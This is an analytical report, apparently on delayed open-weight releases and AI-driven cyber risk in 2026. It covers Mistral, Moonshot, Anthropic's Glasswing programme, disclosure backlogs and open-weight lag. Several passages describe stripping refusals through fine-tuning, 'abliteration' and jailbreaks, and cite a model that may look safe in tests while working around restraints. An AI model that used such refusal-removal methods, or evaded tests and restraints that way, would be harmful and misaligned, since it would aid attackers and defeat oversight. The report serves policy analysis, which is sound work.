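The evidence is thin, but the most plausible reading is that a bad result could have led to a delay of days or to more refusal training, and that only something dramatic would have kept the weights closed. A longer delay is still possible after a release date is announced. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice after saying when it would come, though it had no customers already using a hosted version and expecting the weights to follow.

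The release date also limits the time for testing and retraining. Testers need time to get access, try the model and report their findings, and the developer then needs time to retrain it. Someone should then test the retrained model, because retraining to fix one problem can cause another. If all this has to fit into 23 days, the second round of testing is the easiest step to drop. Mistral published a newer version than the one it had unveiled, and there is no public record of outsiders testing the newer version before its release.

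The independent evidence is nonetheless reassuring. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that had no part in the security tests, scored the preview, and Tom's Hardware compared the results with those of models whose weights were already public.

| Model | Cyber Index | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi, open) | 56 | 63% | 26% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai, open) | 50 | 56% | 20% | 74% |
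| Mistral Large 4 preview | 50 | 51% | 16% | 82% |

An attacker could already download Xiaomi's model, which scored higher than Large 4 overall and on two of the three tests. Large 4 was three points ahead on CyberGym, which tests security work from start to finish. Judging by these scores, Large 4's marginal risk looks small, which is a better argument for publishing it than the refusal rate. But the scores are for the preview, and Mistral said the published model performs better.

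### What a 96.6% refusal rate is worth

At this rate, about 34 of every 1,000 malicious requests to Mistral's own servers get through. If success were random, an attacker would need 29 attempts on average, and the 28 refusals before the first success would give Mistral a good reason to look at the account. When attackers run the model on their own machines, nobody else sees the refusals, and 29 attempts cost almost nothing. In practice some wordings work much better than others, which also favours an attacker who can experiment in private.

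An attacker with the weights isn't limited to 34 in 1,000 either, since fine-tuning can remove most refusals, though it will cost more for a model with a trillion parameters than for a small one. Attackers can often get around refusals without retraining, too. ITPro has reported that open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all showed serious flaws under jailbreaking, which means using clever prompts to get past a model's refusals.

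Large 4 poses a further difficulty because Mistral markets it as willing to do security work. The company complained that filters in closed models block defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it. It reported that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused parts of the task. Hugging Face's trouble with the leading American models in July supports Mistral's complaint.

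But demonstrating that a flaw is real is also the first step of an attack. Mistral says that its safeguards distinguish defensive from offensive work, but to do so the model has to rely largely on what users say about themselves. A provider can check whether a customer is a bank's security team, which a downloaded model cannot do.

Refusal training still has some effect after the weights are published. Few people own the eight graphics processors that Mistral's instructions for Large 4 assume, so many will use the model through a company that hosts it. These users can't alter the weights, and the model refuses their requests much as it did on Mistral's API. Companies that sell hosted access need a commercial licence from Mistral, which gives Mistral some influence over them, but none over a criminal who ignores the licence.

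The special variant for Orange Cyberdefense has a similar weakness. Partners keep a tool that others can't download, which in principle gives them an advantage beyond the closed period. If the variant differs from the public model mainly in refusing less, attackers can get much the same thing by fine-tuning the public weights. The advantage lasts longer if Mistral also trained the variant on security work that it left out of the public model, but Mistral hasn't described the differences.

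### What fits into three weeks

A few weeks of closed deployment can be enough time to test and retrain a model, at least in a rushed form. UK AISI and CAISI needed at most a week for a narrow assessment of K3, and Mistral produced an improved model in 23 days. Few people do this work, and they can begin on the first day.

Hardening involves many more people, most of whom don't know they have a part in it. Using the model to find a flaw may take an afternoon, but the repair has to reach every organisation that runs the software. The K3 assessment suggests that small companies with weak defences would be most exposed. They are also the least likely to read a government report on a Chinese model and reorganise their networks within four days.

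Those companies' needs aren't specific to K3 in any case. Nobody was watching the simulated network, so monitoring, with someone to respond to alarms, would be an obvious improvement. Setting that up takes a budget and usually an outside contractor. For a small firm that started when Mistral opened its API, even choosing the contractor by October 29 would have been quick.

There is no sign that Mistral's partners used October to repair their own or anyone else's software. CNA says their testing improved the model. A developer could also ask partners for repairs, and three weeks might be enough for a few companies that maintain widely used programs and can update them automatically. The developer would have to choose partners for that purpose and start with a list of what to fix.

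### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot repeated its July procedure in the autumn. It opened the API for Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4, according to The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It published them on November 4, when it was already November 5 in Beijing.

Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that this time Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training to limit malicious use. On the company's own test, xdev-bench-hard, the published model solves 81% of the problems, while a version without the restriction solves 90.5%. The restriction therefore doubled the share of problems that the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%.

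IT之家 describes K3.1 Pro as the old K3 with a great deal of additional training. Moonshot therefore probably removed the data only from the additional training, so the model probably retains whatever K3 had learned about hacking before July. Someone could also restore the missing material by fine-tuning. UK AISI tested data filtering on open protein models, a different kind of system, and reported in October that it was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

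This precaution, like any filtering Meta did for Muse Spark Open, came before the closed period. Moonshot reported no outside testing during the 12 days.

Moonshot's own figures leave the marginal risk unclear. It reports an ExploitBench score of 74.7 for K3.1 Pro, compared with 100 for GPT-6 Astra and 54.4 for GLM-5.3, the only other open model for which it lists a score. On xdev-bench-hard, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7, ahead of K3.1 Pro. In July, UK AISI and CAISI had put the original K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, though Moonshot may have run the benchmark differently. If the two scores are comparable, the score of Moonshot's downloadable models more than doubled in just over three months, even with the cybersecurity data removed.

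## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: what defenders did with early access

Moonshot and Mistral each left at most 23 days between opening a model's API and publishing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave selected defenders months of access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public in any form. Although this was not a delayed open release, it tests the assumption behind most such delays, that defenders who get a capability first will use the time to protect people. Anthropic also kept a public count of what happened to many of the flaws its models found.

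### Who received the model, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on April 7. The company had concluded that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would soon have similar models. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many of the partners had already used the model for several weeks.

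The partners could search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. They used the model through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider and never held the weights, so no partner could leak them as Mistral's customer had leaked Miqu. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and expected the work to continue for many months, but set no end date. It conceded that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", while AI would probably advance substantially within a few months.

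On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, which first had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. The new organisations came from 15 countries and from industries such as power, healthcare and communications, but Anthropic declined to name them.

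In August Anthropic began offering a more limited kind of access, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Business customers could have a successor model, Mythos 5, scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not give the model other instructions. On October 6, six months after the launch, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one tier of a permanent programme for security professionals.

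### From a finding to a repair

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has confirmed it, told the software's maintainers and written a fix, and users have installed the fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of most of these steps for open-source software, covering flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Some of the figures for May come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message that Coopersmith (2026) sent to a mailing list for open-source security.

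| Step | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models find a possible flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | | 6,009 |
| The maintainer receives a report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| The maintainer replies | | 3,635 |
| The maintainer releases a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Users install the fix | unknown | unknown |

The first delay is human review. Six outside firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed about one finding in six. Anthropic calls this the rate-limiting step, but confirmed flaws also wait. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so may be duplicates or already fixed, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of them. It sent another 3,225 reports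 directly to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for that.

The second delay is in repairing the flaws, and it is worse. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports and fixed 12% of the reported flaws. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers fixed 532, or about 23 a week. At that rate, fixing the 4,458 that remained would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing else. This estimate is too pessimistic if many reports are mistaken or describe flaws that a maintainer can reasonably ignore. Still, faster review would mostly have lengthened the maintainers' queue.

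The number of repairs is disputed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, and Poireault (2026) reported the same number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, took the figure from a separate Anthropic ledger. Anthropic updates this ledger only occasionally and withholds most details until a disclosure period ends, which probably explains why it shows 15 new fixes since September while Anthropic's dashboard shows about 200. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, the public identification numbers for software flaws, which also suggests that 217 is too low. But even 629 fixes are less than 2% of the possible flaws.

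Organisations that repaired their own code seem to have done much better. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Firefox users don't depend on a volunteer for repairs. Across all partners, Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity, but the company gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

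In the same report, Anthropic wrote that customers of its code-scanning product had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker, publicly available model. That is about 700 a week, roughly thirty times the open-source rate. Anthropic's explanation is that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This is plausible, though the two groups of flaws may also differ in difficulty. Having staff to make the repairs may have mattered more than having the best model.

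### Installing the repair

Anthropic cautions that a maintainer's fix may not be widely installed, and it doesn't measure installation. A rule that tied the publication of weights to the share of systems repaired would therefore need data that nobody publishes for these flaws.

The best general figures on patching come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. The 13,000 organisations surveyed fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38%, even though these are the flaws they have most reason to fix. With about three quarters of these flaws not fully repaired, the 43-day median probably covers only completed repairs and so understates how long organisations typically stay exposed.

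Verizon collected its data before AI tools greatly increased the number of reported flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organisation in Verizon's report already faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. The number of fixes to install has since grown much faster. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (November 13, 2026) reported that Microsoft had released nearly 1,100 security fixes that month and more than 5,100 so far that year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Nearly half of the 2026 fixes came in October and November, half a year after Project Glasswing began. Microsoft had early access to Mythos Preview, but the column credits AI tools in general.

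Distributors add another delay. Most people get the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, through distributions such as Ubuntu and Red Hat. An Anthropic employee reported a serious kernel flaw that attackers could exploit remotely without logging in. The kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable on October 31, according to Hackaday's November 6 column. One researcher counted about 2.1 million potentially exposed servers and had already seen scans that seemed to be looking for the flaw, though nobody had reported large-scale attacks.

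Attackers can also use a released fix to find the flaw it repairs. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) summarises a Google finding that at least one criminal operation no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. An organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix is exposed to attackers who may need much less time to exploit the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix one flaw that was already under attack in November.

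Some vendors now release patches faster. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches, The Next Web reports, and Canonical now lets paying Ubuntu customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them. Canonical's change saves time, but customers must accept the risk of a faulty patch. That risk is a large part of why banks and hospitals take weeks to install patches.

### When the head start ended

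The end date of Mythos Preview's head start depends on which rival models count as comparable. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the simulated company network it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten runs in April, and GPT-5.5 did the same in May. By that measure, another developer had caught up about a month after the launch.

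GPT-5.5 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview, which by May 22 had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. GPT-5.5 was also a hosted model, so OpenAI could monitor it. Kimi K3's weights became available to download on July 27, 111 days after Project Glasswing launched, but K3 was weaker than Mythos Preview and completed the full attack in one of ten runs.

Anthropic's public release, Claude Fable 5, came in between. Anthropic published the system card in June, and US export controls then delayed deployment. In August it described Fable 5 as a first step that had made the Mythos-class model broadly available, with filters blocking security work that could serve either attack or defence. The head start on the most dangerous uses was therefore probably one to four months, and partners who had used the model before April got a few weeks more.

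In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that early access gave defenders any head start. He considers the programme a publicity success, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. If he is right, the partners gained money and attention but no capability that others lacked. Mozilla's results and the British tests are evidence against his view, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, and the British tests measure attacks on a network, not the discovery of flaws. Anthropic itself says that generally available models already found large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them.

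Four months was long enough to repair a single flaw. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Adding Verizon's median of 43 days for installation gives 57 days, so a patch for a flaw reported to a maintainer on April 7 might have been widely installed by early June, after GPT-5.5 came out but before Kimi K3 did. The two-week average, however, can only include flaws that had been fixed. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. In November, three months after Kimi K3's weights came out, most of the reported flaws, counting all severities, still had no fix.

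Six months of searching did not find every flaw. In mid-October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, which Anthropic had already examined with Mythos Preview. For about $1.2 million, OpenAI's system produced 948 working exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, according to Hackaday. Other people patched more than 100 flaws of the same kind during the ten-day scan.

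Independent discovery also shortens defenders' head start on individual flaws. VulnCheck found that the ledger's count of duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already counted 18 flaws that maintainers fixed before Anthropic reported them. Some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated findings. But the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, have also seen different researchers find the same flaws with AI tools, and they now release fixes more often instead of collecting them into batches. Attackers with similar tools can presumably find these flaws too.

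### People without access

About 200 organisations had access by June, but a volunteer with a small project or a ministry in a poor country was unlikely to be among them. The newcomers came from only 15 countries. Most names are withheld, so outsiders can't check whom Anthropic left out.

A small group can still protect many others if its members maintain common software, as Apple does. Anthropic chose many partners on this basis and let open-source maintainers apply for access. This approach does nothing for a tax portal that a local contractor wrote for one government, and it helps little where nobody has time to install updates.

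Giving every such organisation direct access would have made the group much harder to vet. The scanning service Anthropic opened in August is a better answer, because customers can have their own code checked without being able to direct the model. But it came 19 weeks after the launch, when Kimi K3's weights were already public, and it required a business subscription. Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund that month for groups securing open-source software. It pays in usage credits, which would help a project find and draft repairs but would not pay a maintainer's salary.

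### Maintainers who cannot keep up

Many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and Anthropic acknowledged in May that Mythos Preview was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. In *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026), a member of the team that handles security reports for many JavaScript projects says the team stopped all security work from September 17 to October 6. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work, and they needed a rest. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast range of software, had taken a similar break in the summer.

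Poor reports make the overload worse. VulnCheck writes that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service because they did not describe security flaws, and had confirmed six as minor. The other nine were still pending. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirm 94.2% of findings, but both results can be right because a bug can be real without threatening anyone. Garrity found a similar gap in severity ratings. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

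Anthropic's glossary, *About this dashboard*, says that the company considers a flaw's severity and the maintainer's existing workload when it contacts maintainers. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave in March to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws. These measures are sensible, but they add few people who know a particular program well enough to change it safely. A developer planning a closed period could instead report fewer flaws, starting with the ones that attackers are most likely to use.

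Another reason to be selective is that attackers exploit few flaws. Hackaday notes that of roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026, about 200 had reached CISA's list of flaws known to be under attack. VulnCheck reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number is hard to interpret, because a flaw repaired in time would also never appear in a list of attacks. If defenders could tell in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, four months would look far more adequate, but attackers may also exploit more flaws as attacks become cheaper.

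### Internal use while the public waits

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in its mid-2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment* that such gaps between internal and public use can be dangerous in themselves.

The essay's argument concerns AI systems that do AI research. A company uses its newest model internally to build the next one, and the first model's goals can influence its successor's. If the first model has goals nobody intended, or serves only a few people at the company, the successor may inherit the problem. Testing the successor before its public release may then come too late. A model capable of taking power could appear safe in tests or work around attempts to restrain it, and competition would push the company to release it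 anyway. Meanwhile, the public and most of government see only older models, so they may not react in time. The essay recommends against delaying public deployment unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The essay concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term and might be a step towards delaying internal use. It also concedes that public release speeds up rivals' research, which may be the greatest drawback of release. The essay judges the risk of a worldwide catastrophe from Mythos-level models to be low, but Project Glasswing was mainly meant to prevent more ordinary harm, such as attacks on hospitals and banks. A reader could accept that estimate and still want those organisations to get a few months' warning.

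The objection is weaker when a developer opens an API to everyone and withholds only the weights, because outsiders can see what the model does from the first day. It applies fully when a developer gives access only to selected partners before any public launch. According to the essay, such limited access is likely to miss most of the benefits of a public release. Giving outside defenders and evaluators access on the day staff begin using the model would partly remedy this. For Mythos Preview, that could have lengthened the head start by up to six weeks, minus any early access the partners already had.

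### Repairs that take years

Changing the encryption that software relies on takes far longer than patching a flaw. Public-key cryptography lets computers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key, and it protects online banking, messages and software updates. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the versions now in common use. The US standards agency NIST published the first replacements, called post-quantum standards, in 2024.

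On November 30, 2026, Anthropic said that an algorithm it had developed lowered its long-term confidence in two major post-quantum standards. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, ahead of a January 1 deadline in existing rules. The UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, also advised urgent action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cloudflare called on all organisations to migrate as soon as possible.

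Officials said at the same time that the discoveries posed no immediate threat. Anthropic said its own finding had no practical consequences for today's systems, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Urge Companies to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic still recommended the new standards, but alongside a second method, in systems that can switch quickly if either one fails. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company knew of something important but could not yet reveal the details. The public therefore can't judge how serious the discoveries are.

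The warning was urgent because replacing encryption is slow. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026) quotes Dustin Moody, a NIST cryptographer, who said past changes took 10 to 15 years. Counting from 2024, a change that long would finish in 2034 at the earliest, while some experts see a significant chance that a quantum computer able to break current encryption will arrive between 2029 and 2031. One consultant estimates that the change would cost 2.5% to 5% of a year's IT budget, spread over several years.

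Some of the migration has gone much faster. Cloudflare says 73% of the human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption, two years after the first standards. A few companies make the common browsers and run much of the infrastructure behind websites, so they can change both ends of a connection without asking users to do anything. Bank machinery, industrial equipment and old government systems can't be updated this way. Migration also can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and may decrypt later.

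If a model could break widely used encryption, keeping its weights closed for four months would cover about 3% of a ten-year migration. Browser makers and network companies could do useful work in that time, while a hospital might at best find out which of its devices need replacing.

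## How soon a comparable open model appears

Withholding a model's weights keeps a capability from the public only until someone else publishes a comparable model. The *open-weight lag* is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given measure. Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 fall between three and eight months. They differ partly because researchers use different tests and calculate the lag in different ways.

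### Counting the months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in a period, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date. Epoch AI first reported an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on the index, for January 2023 to October 2025. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found four months and 8 points.

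"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. The researchers resample their benchmark data many times and count an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If they required the open model to score higher outright, the 2026 lag would be six months.

Estimates of the lag also depend on the starting date. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index when it came out on April 20, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scores 153.5. Ignoring the uncertainty in these scores, K2.6 came out five months after the frontier passed its level, but more than eight months after GPT-5's launch. Epoch AI counts from the later date. A company that wants to know how long it can keep a new capability out of public reach needs the longer count, because it starts withholding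 the model when it first has it.

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), measures the lag from the first closed model to reach a given score on Artificial Analysis's general index. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But this is the lag on release day. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so if better ones came every two months, the average lag would be about a month longer. The gap in ability can also be wide even when the lag is short. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

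Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that it narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, while Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag in 2026 than before. AISI thinks the four-to-eight-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers can practise on, and because closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

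Most of the leading open models are now Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

### Hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In one, each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

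The other test used simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that the institute also used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, outside the range in the headline.

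Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model completes each step 98% of the time and can't retry, it finishes a 32-step attack in about 52% of attempts. At 95% per step, that falls to about 19%. Real models can retry, and AISI could not tell whether they stalled because a step was too hard or because they lost track of a long plan. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In its internal tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

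Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured the length of the offensive cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study drew on 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The best closed models had a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks, and open models trailed them by 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the task length models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

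Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how much the answer depends on the test, because several groups examined it within about two months:

- CAISI, the American government's testing centre, put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
- Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a lag of six to seven months on a hacking version of the Epoch index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the newest closed models scored 171. Epoch AI built this version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and some models have scores from only a few of them.
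- Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was about five months older. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance.
- The security firm Irregular ran it through 13 multi-stage attacks, of which it completed three at least once. Irregular had first seen this level of performance in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That suggests a lag of about eight months.
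- On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 reportedly beat two closed models released that summer, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no lag at all. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

Anthropic and Z.ai both have a commercial interest in a short lag, since Anthropic sells closed models and warns against open ones, and Z.ai wants customers for GLM-5.3. Estimates from CAISI and the Epoch researchers suggest a lag of four to seven months, the same range UK AISI estimated for the previous generation. In July, UK AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching it by autumn, at least for writing exploits.

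### Why the hacking figure doesn't apply to biology

AISI tested only hacking and wrote that its results don't measure other capabilities. The caution makes sense because developers catch up at different speeds in different fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. On ExploitBench, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, and Kimi K3 scored less than half that despite doing well on popular benchmarks.

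Hacking and coding are also unusually easy to train for, because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works. A developer can have a model practise on thousands of tasks and reinforce whatever succeeds, which isn't possible for laboratory protocols because they can't be checked that way. A developer may also filter biology data out of the training set, which would lengthen the lag in biology without affecting coding. But the lag in biology could also be shorter, because some dangerous tasks consist of explaining published knowledge, which open models may already do well. A developer deciding whether to publish a model with dangerous biological skills therefore needs a separate comparison for biology.

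### What a delay can deny

Suppose a developer has a closed frontier model and someone else will release the weights of a comparable one in six months. If the developer releases its weights after two months, the public gets the capability four months earlier than it otherwise would. If it waits eight months, the delay keeps the capability from the public for the first six months and achieves almost nothing in the last two.

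If a model is no better than existing open models, the lag is zero, and delaying its release withholds almost nothing from the public. This is why OpenAI could defend publishing gpt-oss by comparing it with models that people could already download.

GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models at hacking but probably ahead of every other open model, so Z.ai's only relevant rivals were other publishers of open weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, about two months after GLM-5.3's, and reported that it beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. If Moonshot's figures are right, never releasing GLM-5.3's weights would have kept this level of exploit writing from the public for only about two months.

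That estimate assumes that K3.1 Pro would have arrived on the same day even if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed. Z.ai's rivals might have been slower in that case, because open releases let them study a published model and train on its output. The lag was measured while several companies were regularly publishing models, and it would probably be longer if they stopped.

Some doubt that withholding weights for a few months matters much. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought hacking would have increased sooner, but without a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. On October 30, after a wave of serious flaws that people were calling "Black October",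 Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it.

One weakness in his comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived after Anthropic's partners, Microsoft and others had spent about five months repairing software. Attackers with Mythos Preview's weights in April would have faced more unrepaired flaws, so the calm month in September may partly result from the delay. The calm is also hard to interpret because victims often discover break-ins late. GLM-5.3 is also clearly useful to attackers. Epoch AI reports that it used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

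### Whether competitors cancel a delay

Opponents of delays often argue that a rival will publish an equivalent model anyway. The lag estimates support this argument over a period of several months, but they rely on benchmark scores, and a model with a similar score can be less useful. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which six leading models tried 11 tasks from the institute's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best closed models did the well-defined tasks fairly well, but open models struggled even with those. In a test by Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, though the two sets of attacks were not identical.

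Memorized code can also inflate a model's scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training, according to Help Net Security. Closed models also do this. An attacker can't rely on memorized code when targeting a company's private software, so the model may be less useful there than its scores suggest.

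The largest open models, such as Kimi K3, need expensive hardware. Epoch researchers found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor match frontier models within a year. People who run models at home may therefore wait several months longer than those who can rent bigger machines.

But most people don't need to own the hardware. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. Anthropic used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, to build an attack from two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of work by the model, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. A company that hosts an open model can still refuse requests or close accounts, but GLM-5.3's own refusals are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced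 cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

A delay is most likely to hold back people with little skill, who need a model that someone has already stripped of its refusals and packaged to run with a few clicks. Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", which edits the weights directly to weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and the altered model still performed most ordinary tasks. After the weights are released, unskilled users therefore have to wait only until someone posts such a version, which probably takes days or weeks for a popular model.

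### Distillation, theft and rival launches

In *distillation*, a rival sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This costs much less than working out independently how to produce such replies. A public API during the closed period therefore gives rivals the access they need to build a comparable open model sooner. The developer can look for accounts that send systematic requests in bulk, but a careful rival can spread its requests over many accounts.

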